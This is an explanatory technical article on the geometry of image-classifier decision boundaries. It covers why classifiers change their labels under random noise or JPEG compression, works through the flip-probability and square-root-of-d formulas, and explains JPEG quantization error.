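# Why image classifiers change their answer after JPEG compression or incidental noise

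## Decision boundaries, minimal perturbations and incidental corruption

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and its answer can change when someone saves the picture again as a smaller file. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a Pembroke Welsh corgi that the classifier MobileNetV2 labels correctly before JPEG compression at quality 10 but labels "Norwich terrier" afterwards.

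Quality 10 is a harsh setting on a scale that runs to 100, but milder compression can also change a classifier's answer. *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives three photographs that ResNet50, another widely used classifier, gets right in the original and wrong at quality 75, the default in a common imaging library. Researchers already knew about adversarial perturbations, which are changes, often too small to see, chosen to make a classifier err. They did not know whether equally slight changes could alter the label unintentionally until *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) documented that compression, resizing and cropping all produce such changes. An unintended change of this kind is usually called a corruption. Whether a given corruption changes a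 photograph's label depends largely on geometry, which takes a few definitions to explain.

### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), here on a scale from 0 to 1. A modern classifier passes this list through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. The network outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most classifiers also report a confidence, which they compute with the softmax function. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted.

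An image described by d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, with those numbers as its coordinates. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, has larger images, which classifiers commonly crop to 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. ImageNet's photographs are already compressed, as Ma and colleagues point out, so the "original" in an ImageNet experiment has usually lost some detail before the experiment begins.

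The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences across all d values. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large distance. Image files typically store each value in 256 grey levels, so one grey level is a step of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, moves the image by √3,072/255, or about 0.22. The same shift moves a 224 by 224 image by about 1.52. That is farther than changing a single value from 0 to 1, which moves the image by 1 and may well leave a visible dot.

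### The boundary and the distance to it

A classifier divides the space of images into regions, each with one predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their scores are equal, but only the part where no third class scores higher affects the prediction. The minimal perturbation of an image is the smallest change that alters its predicted class, and its length, r, is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. By convention, landing exactly on the boundary counts as a change of class.

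This definition allows a change in any direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) state explicitly in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the perturbed point need not look like anything in the data. A small r therefore means that some nearby point has a different label, but a camera or JPEG encoder might never produce that point.

For a linear classifier, r has an exact formula. Take two classes and a single score

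f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a list of d weights, w·x multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant. A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second, so the boundary is the flat surface on which f(x) = 0. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along w (or directly against it) moves the score most, by the length of δ times the length of w. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a change of length

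r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The change that does it is −f(x)w/‖w‖², a formula that also appears in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one such distance for every rival class. Each distance is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is r, which may not be the distance to the boundary with the second-placed class. For example, the second-placed class might trail by 2 points with a weight difference of length 10, while the third-placed class trails by 3 points with a weight difference of length 30. The boundary with the second-placed class is then 0.2 away, and the boundary with the third-placed class is only 0.1 away.

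### Estimating the distance with attacks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and there is no such formula for r. Computing r exactly for a deep network is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which are algorithms that search for a nearby image with a different label. Three attacks appear often in the literature on compression and noise.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, raising or lowering every input value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's training error.
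- Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method behind a photograph of a cat in OpenAI's *robust adversarial inputs* that a classifier labels "desktop computer", takes many small steps of this kind and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond an allowed distance.
- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in *DeepFool* (2015), treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that linear approximation with the formula above, and repeats until the label changes.

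FGSM and many uses of PGD limit the largest change to any single value instead of the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Changing all d values by exactly ε gives a Euclidean length of ε√d, so the limit of 8/255 that is common in work on CIFAR-10 allows a length of up to about 1.74.

A successful attack shows that r is at most the distance the attack travelled, but r may be smaller, because a closer error may lie in a direction the search never tried. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on a photograph of a panda with one particular wrong class as the target and found an error at distance 0.189. When they allowed any wrong class, they found one at 0.024, about an eighth as far. Published values of r for neural networks are therefore upper estimates. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because some defences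 only flatten the gradients that the search follows and leave the nearby errors in place.

### Confidence, margin and distance

A classifier's output alone does not determine how close an image is to the decision boundary. The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score (some authors use the true class instead of the predicted one). Like r, it is zero on the boundary and positive inside a region. But *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the logit margin is a difference between outputs, whereas r is a distance between inputs. The relationship between them depends on how steeply the scores change as the image changes, and neither the margin nor the confidence contains that information.

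A classifier can be very confident about an image that lies close to its decision boundary. Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes CIFAR-10 images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and each of its 3,072 weights is +1 or −1. The weight vector then has length √3,072, about 55.4. If an image has a score of 5, which is the logit margin when there are two classes, softmax gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. The image's distance to the boundary is 5/55.4, about 0.09. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of 0.0016 per value, less than half a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store half a grey level, but changing every value by one full grey level, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, would lower the score by 3,072/255, about 12. The score would then be −7, and the classifier would report the other class with 99.9% confidence.

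Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten shrinks every score tenfold and lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 62%, but the boundary does not move and r is still 0.09. The score ranks images correctly by distance from the boundary within this one linear classifier, but not across classifiers. It may not do so within a neural network either, because the steepness of the score varies from place to place.

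The calculation also assumes a change that lines up with the weights at all 3,072 values. Random noise almost never does. If the boundary is nearly flat, the noise must have a length on the order of √d times r before it is likely to change the class.

Real networks behave like the first half of the example. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) describes a photograph that the network OverFeat labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, with a probability of 0.99. One FGSM step of 1/255 per input value changed the label to "rock crab", with a probability of 0.93, and reduced the probability of "agama" to 0.00006. The photograph was therefore within 1/255 per input value of a decision boundary, despite the high confidence of the original prediction.

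Confidence can still be a useful guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked when the logit margin can stand in for that distance. They call a network margin-consistent if the margin and the distance rank all images in the same order, and they prove that a cut-off on the margin can separate the images within any chosen distance of the boundary from the rest if and only if the network has this property. They then used an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point to estimate the distance for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100. The two rankings agreed well in most of the networks they tested, but two networks showed a much weaker relation. The highest rank correlation was 0.86, which means that about 93% of image pairs were in the same order on both measures.

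All of these networks had undergone training meant to make them robust, typically adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarially perturbed images with their correct labels. They were chosen because in a network without such training, practically every image lies close to the boundary and the differences in distance may mean little. The result therefore doesn't justify inferring r from the confidence of an ordinary classifier. Measurements on ordinary photographs suggest that the two are only loosely connected in such classifiers. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed the same pictures with five phones and collected the cases in which MobileNetV2, which had no robustness training, classified one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. Confidence was low in most of these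 cases, but in a noticeable group it was very high for one phone's photograph and low for the other's.

### Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness

Because r describes a single image, researchers need a measure that covers a whole collection to compare classifiers. Two are in common use. Ford and colleagues define both using the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. They assume that a perturbed image keeps the correct label of the clean one. This is safe for light compression but doubtful when the damage is so heavy that a person could no longer tell what the picture shows.

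Adversarial robustness at a distance ε is the probability that a clean image x has no error within that distance:

P[dist(x, E) > ε].

Corruption robustness is the probability that an image drawn from a given distribution of corrupted images is not itself an error:

P[x ∉ E].

If the classifier labels an image correctly, r is the distance to the error set. That distance is zero for a misclassified image, but r is still positive because it measures the distance to any change of label, including a change from wrong to right. Compression changes some labels from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes offset each other in a study that reports only overall accuracy.

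An image is not adversarially robust if even one point within ε of it is misclassified, however unlikely anyone is to hit that point by accident. Corruption robustness depends instead on how likely the corruption is to land in the error set. If the errors near an image form a thin sliver, an attacker will find it, but random noise will nearly always miss it. If the errors fill everything beyond a nearby flat boundary, noise is more likely to reach them, and how much more likely depends on the length of the noise and on d.

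Test accuracy does not determine either figure. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard show this with artificial square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter, by an amount a, in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that only adds up the brightness of all the pixels sorts these images perfectly. For images with d pixels, its distance to the boundary is a√d. With 5 by 5 pixels and a = 0.01, that distance is 0.05, and darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.01 puts it exactly on the boundary. Reducing a brings the boundary arbitrarily close while the accuracy stays perfect. No other linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average distance to the boundary on this task. A classifier that responds to the direction of the line can do far better, because changing its answer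 requires visibly redrawing the line. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but cannot tell the two kinds of image apart.

The standard test of corruption robustness at larger scale is ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies a range of corruptions, including JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs. Compression fits the probabilistic definition of corruption robustness a little awkwardly. Random noise differs each time it is applied, so a single image has some probability of crossing the decision boundary. A JPEG encoder at a fixed quality setting always produces the same compression error (the decompressed image minus the original) for a given image. That error either moves the image across the boundary or doesn't, so a probability enters only when the test covers many images.

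## How close to the boundary an image must be for random noise to change its class

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, the probability that random noise moves the image across it depends only on the strength of the noise and the image's distance r from the boundary.

### The flip probability for a flat boundary

Suppose we add isotropic noise n, which is equally strong in every direction, to an image at distance r from the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b. The noise consists of d independent random numbers, one per input value, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

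Let u be the direction that leads straight from the image to the boundary, written as d numbers whose squares add up to 1. The noise moves the image partly along u and partly parallel to the boundary. The parallel part never changes the score, however long it is. The predicted class therefore changes, or flips, exactly when the movement along u is at least r. That movement is

u·n = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_d n_d.

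A sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal. The mean of this one is 0, and its variance is the sum of the variances of its terms:

u₁²σ² + u₂²σ² + … + u_d²σ² = σ²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²) = σ².

The movement towards the boundary thus has standard deviation σ, the same as the noise on a single input value, no matter how many input values there are. The flip probability is

P(flip) = P(u·n ≥ r) = Φ(−r/σ),

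where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The noise as a whole is much longer than σ. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is R = σ√d, and in high dimensions the actual length rarely strays far from that. Replacing σ with R/√d gives the same formula in terms of length:

P(flip) = Φ(−r√d/R).

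For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072. Noise with σ = 0.1, about 25 grey levels per value, is plainly visible as grain and has a typical length of 5.54. The table shows its effect on images at four distances from a flat boundary.

| Distance r | r/σ | Noise length divided by r | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 111 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 28 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 14 | 0.003% |

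In the last row, the noise moves the image 14 times the distance to the boundary but changes its class only about three times in 100,000, because nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. Only images within about σ of the boundary are fragile. Even an image right next to a flat boundary changes class only half the time, because half of all noise points away from the boundary.

Many CIFAR-10 images lie that close. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 test images that their networks classified correctly. In an ordinarily trained network, 46 of the images had a boundary within 0.1, and 98 had one within 0.25. If those boundaries were flat, noise with σ = 0.1 would flip each of the 46 with a probability of at least 16%. In an adversarially trained network, the search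 found no boundary within 0.5 for 72 of the images. A flat boundary at that distance would be five standard deviations away, and the same noise would flip the image with a probability below one in a million.

With fainter noise, where σ is one grey level (0.0039), an image at distance 0.1 is 25 standard deviations from the boundary, so in practice the noise will never change its class. The image must be within about 0.008 of the boundary for the probability of a change to exceed 2%.

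The number of input values matters only when the length of the noise is fixed. Noise of length 5.54 on a 224 by 224 image has a σ of 0.014, because it spreads over 150,528 values. At distance 0.1 from a flat boundary, this image changes class in about one in a trillion trials, compared with 16% of trials for the small CIFAR-10 image.

### The square-root-of-d law

The formula also gives the length random noise can have before its probability of changing the class exceeds a chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, r/σ = 2.33, so the length is √d × r/2.33, or 0.43√d × r. A different limit changes the constant but not the factor √d.

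Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved this law for linear classifiers in 2015. They consider a sphere centered on the image, with a cap cut off by the classifier's flat boundary. The cap's share of the sphere's surface is the probability that random noise with length equal to the sphere's radius changes the class. They take the largest sphere whose cap holds at most a share ε of the surface. For ε = 1%, their theorem puts the radius of this sphere between 0.31 and 1.07 times √d × r, a range that contains the 0.43 from the formula.

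They also measured both distances on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. After scaling each image to length 1, they trained a linear classifier to tell fours from fives. The average distance to its boundary was 0.08, and random noise had to reach an average length of 0.97 before 1% of the noise samples changed the class. With √d = 28, the formula predicts 0.96. For two classifiers with curved boundaries, polynomials of degree two and three, the formula predicts 2.3 and 2.9, somewhat more than the measured 2.15 and 2.51. Curvature may explain the difference, but the values of r used in the formula may also be too large, since the search for the nearest boundary point gives only upper estimates.

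### Noise that is partly adversarial

Random noise and adversarial perturbations are two ends of a range. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied the cases in between, which they call semi-random noise. They pick m random directions, which span a subspace of dimension m, and look for the shortest perturbation in that subspace that changes the class. The search is fully adversarial and finds r when m = d, and is limited to one random line, in either direction, when m = 1.

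For a linear classifier, the length it needs is about

√(d/m) × r.

A perturbation inside the subspace can use only the part of u that lies inside it. The squares of u's components add up to 1, and a random subspace contains, on average, a share m/d of that total. This part of u therefore has a length of about √(m/d), so moving one unit in the best available direction brings the image only about √(m/d) closer to the boundary.

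If m is 1% of d, the usable part has length √0.01 = 0.1, so the perturbation has to be ten times as long as r. Typical random noise needs a length on the order of √d × r, which is 388r for a 224 by 224 image. Controlling one direction in a hundred reduces this to 10r. If a perturbation of length r is imperceptible, one of length 10r may be too, so noise that is almost entirely random can still be dangerous when somebody chooses the small remaining part.

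The theorem also bounds how far the required length can depart from this average, depending on the subspace chosen. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes on images of this size, and m equal to 1% of d, the required length is between 9.2r and 10.9r with at least 90% probability. It varies much more along a single random line. It exceeds about 1.5√d × r for half of all lines, and 16√d × r for one in twenty, because those lines run almost parallel to the boundary.

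Practical attacks exploit the same effect. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites the attack *SimBA* as motivation. On ImageNet, SimBA changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen input values out of roughly 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. For a random subspace of that size, the law gives a factor of about 9.5. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. In their example, d/m was 228, which gives a factor of about 15. The hidden words changed the predicted class to "pineapple", although the altered photograph looked the same as the original. The theorem does not strictly cover this example because the words do not span a random subspace.

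### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and Fawzi and colleagues extended their theorem to them under a condition on the curvature. At each boundary point they fit the largest possible ball on either side of the boundary so that it touches the boundary there. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary between two classes. Apart from a correction factor that is close to 1 when m is large, the condition is

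κ × r ≤ 0.2 × m/d.

If it holds for every rival class near enough to matter, the required length is between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) × r, again up to factors close to 1.

The ratio m/d comes from geometry. To move an image r closer to the boundary, a semi-random perturbation needs a length of about √(d/m) × r, almost all of it parallel to the boundary's tangent plane. Over a distance s along that plane, a surface with curvature κ bends away from it by about κs²/2. Here s is about √(d/m) × r, so the bend is about κr²d/(2m). Under the condition, this is less than a tenth of r.

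This condition is strict. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.1 and m equal to 1% of d, the radius of curvature must be at least 50, while the diagonal of the whole space of possible images, from all black to all white, is 55.4. For a single random direction, the radius would have to exceed 1,500. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, which random noise may never reach.

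The law fits measurements on real networks better than one would expect from the condition. Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. They used a search similar to DeepFool on 1,000 images per network and divided the length they found by √(d/m) × r, so a perfect prediction would give 1.

| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
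|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are off by at most 10%. The ± figures are standard deviations across images, and they are largest for MNIST, where 1% of d is only about eight directions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly straight except at junctions, where the boundaries with two different classes meet. The table stops at m = d/100, though, well short of fully random noise.

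Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the same law in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran PGD inside random m-dimensional subspaces on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with smaller networks. For each m, they plotted the share of images misclassified against the maximum perturbation length. The curves nearly coincided once they multiplied the length by √(m/d), as the law predicts.

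When the limit applied to the largest change to any single value instead of the Euclidean length, the right factor was m/d without the square root. Under a Euclidean limit, an attacker with fewer values to change can change each of them more. A per-value limit prevents this, so the effect the attacker can have shrinks in direct proportion to the number of values they control. Even so, the attacker's success fell sharply only when they controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

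### Uniform noise and coarsely rounded pixels

Noise in real images often isn't Gaussian. For example, rounding pixel values to a few levels produces errors spread roughly evenly between minus half and plus half a step. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the law to a family of uniform distributions that includes both this kind of error and sparse noise, which falls mainly on a few pixels.

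The square root of d still applies in nearly all of these cases, as long as the classifier depends on many input values. The movement towards the boundary is then a sum of many small independent contributions, and such a sum is close to normally distributed even if its terms are not. The extreme exception is a classifier that depends on a single input value. Noise on the other values can't affect it, so to change the class, uniform noise must be able to change that one value by as much as an attacker would. High dimensions then give no protection against random noise.

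For curved boundaries, Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with one called "locally approximately flat". It uses two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent plane at the point nearest the image, one at distance (1 − γ)r from the image and the other at (1 + γ)r. Within a ball of radius η around the image, everything on the near side of the first plane must keep the image's class, and everything beyond the second must have a different class. The boundary may wiggle or have corners between the planes, so the condition can also apply to the many neural networks whose boundaries are made of flat pieces with sharp edges. A condition on smooth curvature does not apply to those boundaries.

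Under this condition the bounds for a linear classifier change only by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. In the example with r = σ = 0.1, a γ of 0.2 would put the flip probability between about 12% and 21%, instead of at 16%. This "local" condition covers a large region, however, because the ball has to contain the noise and η must therefore be on the order of √d × r. The noise in that example has a length of 5.54, so the boundary must stay between two planes 0.04 apart over a region more than a hundred times as wide. Franceschi and colleagues note that the results still hold if this is true of most of the region, so the boundary can go outside the planes in a few directions that noise rarely takes.

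They checked their estimate with a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and obtained a constant of 0.72 for a flip probability of 1.5%. With the same constant, the estimate also closely matched the noise tolerance of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs, for every type of uniform noise they tried. The VGG-19 test used fully random noise on a deep network, unlike the semi-random experiments.

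The rounding experiment used 8,000 ImageNet photographs and VGG-19. Let r∞ be the smallest amount such that changing every input value by at most r∞ can change the class. The estimate for the largest harmless rounding step is

Δ = (2 × 0.72/√π) × √d × r∞,

or about 315r∞ for a 224 by 224 image. Suppose an attacker could change the class by altering every value by just a tenth of a grey level. The formula then permits steps of about 32 grey levels, which leaves eight levels, or 3 bits, per colour value instead of the usual 256 levels, or 8 bits. Each doubling of r∞ saves one more bit.

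Franceschi and colleagues compared this prediction with the smallest number of bits at which each photograph kept its label. The prediction was a good approximation, and most photographs kept their label at about 3 bits despite obvious visual damage. They chose the levels to fit each image, which probably helped because it makes the rounding errors smaller than evenly spaced levels would. They also used dithering, which scatters rounding errors among neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas don't break up into bands. This probably helped too, because dithering makes the error look more like random noise, as the formula assumes, so plain rounding might do more harm.

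### Where the derivation can fail

The flip-probability formula treats the boundary as one flat sheet and the noise as equally strong in all directions. Small departures from flatness can matter because the noise is so long. If the boundary curves by the same small amount in every direction and wraps around the image, like the inside of a very large sphere, the sideways movement of length R brings the image closer to it by about HR²/2, where H is the curvature. The flip probability becomes approximately

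Φ(−(r − HR²/2)/σ).

With r = σ = 0.1 and R = 5.54, a curvature of only 0.0065 cancels r and raises the flip probability from 16% to 50%. A sphere with this curvature has a radius of about 154 and would look flat in any plot of the image's surroundings. If the boundary bends away from the image with the same curvature, the probability falls to 2.3%. If it bends towards the image in some directions and away in others, H is the average curvature and the effects partly cancel.

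This is consistent with the proof in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) that Φ(−r/σ) remains the leading term for a smooth curved boundary. The proof covers noise that shrinks towards zero in a fixed number of dimensions. The curvature correction shrinks with σ², faster than σ, but it adds up over all d directions, and images have thousands of them.

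Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away in others. It was much flatter within randomly chosen subspaces than within subspaces of adversarial directions, which helps explain why a formula for flat boundaries works for random noise. In networks without adversarial training, the boundary near ordinary images tended to bend away from the image when averaged over directions, so the formula would overstate how likely random noise is to change the class. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

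Another of their results has the opposite implication, that noise has more ways to cross a boundary than the formula allows for. After finding the shortest path to the boundary, they searched for the shortest path at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. If there were a single flat boundary, no path at right angles to the shortest one would cross it. Yet in the ordinarily trained network, the tenth such path still reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. Imperfect searches may account for part of this, but curvature in the adversarial directions or the boundaries of several other classes must account for the rest. Finding out how much these effects matter in total requires direct counts of flips in neural networks, such as those by Ford and colleagues, which a later section describes.

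Having several rival classes nearby can also raise the flip probability. If r_k is the distance to the boundary with class k, the flip probability is at least the largest Φ(−r_k/σ) and at most the sum of them all. An image 2σ from one flat boundary flips 2.3% of the time. If all nine rival classes in CIFAR-10 were at that distance, the probability could be as high as 20%. With the 999 rivals in ImageNet at 3σ each, the individual probabilities of 0.13% add up to more than 100%, so the upper limit is useless.

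Such crowding should be rare when the noise is weak. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) analyses a theoretical classifier with noisy scores and finds that the share of inputs that flip to the second-placed class is proportional to the noise. The share whose flip depends on a third class is at most proportional to the square of the noise, because three scores must be nearly tied. Halving the noise therefore halves the first share and cuts the upper limit on the second to a quarter. Adversarial training may make crowding more common. Paiton and colleagues found that it increased the variety of rival classes near images of every CIFAR-10 class except birds and ships. But it also moves the boundaries farther from the images, which counteracts this effect.

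If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation along u, which may be very different from the average over all directions. Franceschi and colleagues tested this by adding noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same total strength for every photograph. If the boundary's direction were unrelated to the positions of the white pixels, the noise needed to flip 15% of the samples on VGG-19 should have been between half and twice √d × r. Most photographs fell roughly within this range, but those with many white pixels often needed more noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels frequently belong to the background, so their positions are related to the boundary's direction.

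## Why JPEG error is not random noise

JPEG compression error is much larger in some directions of the input space than in others, and the image determines it completely. Isotropic noise has neither property, so the flip-probability formula Φ(−r/σ) can be badly wrong for compression even when the decision boundary is flat. The size of the formula's error depends on how the encoder processes the image.

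### How JPEG compresses an image

ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), the official specification of JPEG, leaves the choice of colour representation to applications. Nearly all of them begin by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values, R, G and B, into a brightness value

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which are rescaled versions of B − Y and R − Y. The conversion itself loses almost nothing.

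Most encoders then replace the colour values in each 2 by 2 group of pixels with their average, because people see fine colour detail poorly. This step, called colour subsampling, discards half the numbers in the image. Suppose the Cb values of four neighbouring pixels are 100, 140, 100 and 140. A simple decoder assigns 120 to all four, so each is off by 20. When the image is converted back to red, green and blue, that error changes each pixel's blue value by 35 grey levels and its green value by 7.

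The encoder next cuts Y, Cb and Cr separately into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform. With s(x, y) for the value in column x and row y of a block, both counted from 0 to 7, the transform computes 64 coefficients

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where the sum runs over all 64 values, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. Each coefficient measures how much of one fixed wave pattern the block contains. The first, S(0, 0), is eight times the block's average. Higher values of u and v stand for finer patterns, up to stripes or checks that alternate from one pixel to the next. The transform loses nothing and preserves Euclidean length, so an error of length 10 in the coefficients is also an error of length 10 in the block's values.

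Most of the loss in the brightness channel comes from the next stage, where the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u, v) and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. It packs these whole numbers into the file without further loss. The decoder multiplies them by the same step sizes, reverses the transform, adds 128, clips values to the range from 0 to 255 and converts the colours back.

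Encoders may use their own steps, but ITU provides two example tables, one for brightness and one for colour, based on experiments on what viewers notice. The brightness steps range from 10 for one of the coarsest patterns to 121 for one of the finest. The colour steps start at 17 and reach 99 for most patterns. Common JPEG software multiplies these steps by 2 at quality setting 25, by 1 at 50 and by one half at 75. According to ITU, halving the example steps usually makes the decompressed image nearly indistinguishable from the source. Yet ResNet50 misclassified three of Ma and colleagues' photographs at quality 75, which uses those halved steps.

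### One row of coefficients

The table shows what rounding does to eight invented coefficients. The step sizes come from the first row of the ITU's brightness table, and lower rows correspond to finer patterns.

| Coefficient | Step | Stored number | Decoded value | Error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 16 | 15 | 240 | +4 | 8 |
| −43 | 11 | −4 | −44 | −1 | 5.5 |
| 27 | 10 | 3 | 30 | +3 | 5 |
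| −19 | 16 | −1 | −16 | +3 | 8 |
| 14 | 24 | 1 | 24 | +10 | 12 |
| −17 | 40 | 0 | 0 | +17 | 20 |
| 9 | 51 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 25.5 |
| −6 | 61 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 30.5 |

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step is off by at most half the step. That limit rises from 8 to 30.5 along this row, with a dip at the second and third coefficients. The squared errors add up to 541, and the four finest patterns account for 506 of that.

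JPEG rounds the last three coefficients to zero, which removes their patterns from the block, so each error is the original value with its sign reversed. The error at these high frequencies therefore can't be larger than the original coefficient. A step of 61 allows an error of up to 30.5, but the coefficient was only −6, so the error is 6. Smooth areas of a photograph have little high-frequency error because they contain little fine detail, while edges, fur and foliage have much more.

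JPEG compression involves no randomness, and *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly models compression as a deterministic transformation. Adding random noise a second time would do as much damage as the first, but compressing the decompressed image again at the same setting changes it very little, because its coefficients already lie close to multiples of the quantization steps.

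Let e be the compression error and u, as before, the direction straight from the image to a flat boundary. The predicted class changes exactly when u·e is at least r. If e were isotropic noise, u·e would have mean 0 and standard deviation σ across a large collection of photographs, but compression can change both.

### Error that is stronger in some directions

Franceschi and colleagues worked out how the standard deviation matters. They considered Gaussian noise with mean zero and any covariance matrix Σ, a d by d table that contains the variance of the noise at each input value and describes how the noise at different values varies together. They scaled Σ so that the variances add up to 1. For a linear classifier with weights w, the length of noise that an image tolerates before its flip probability reaches a chosen limit is

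r × ‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖,

times a constant that depends only on the limit. Here √Σ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.

The formula follows from the same reasoning as the one for isotropic noise. If the noise has typical length R, its movement towards the boundary has standard deviation

s = R × ‖√Σ w‖ / ‖w‖,

and the flip probability is Φ(−r/s). For a limit of 1%, the constant is again 0.43, and Franceschi and colleagues' theorem puts it between 0.33 and 1.10. For isotropic noise every input value has variance 1/d, and the formula reduces to the familiar √d × r.

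Suppose all the noise falls in a tenth of the directions, with equal strength in each. If half of the squared length of the classifier's weights is in those directions, s is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as for isotropic noise of the same length, so the image tolerates less than half as much noise. If the weights lie entirely within the noisy directions, s is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. If they lie entirely outside those directions, noise of any length leaves the class unchanged.

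For JPEG, the natural directions are the wave patterns of the cosine transform. If the errors of different coefficients are uncorrelated, s² is a weighted average of their variances, where each pattern's weight is its share of the squared length of w. Compression error therefore does more harm than isotropic noise of the same length when the classifier relies heavily on the patterns that JPEG damages most.

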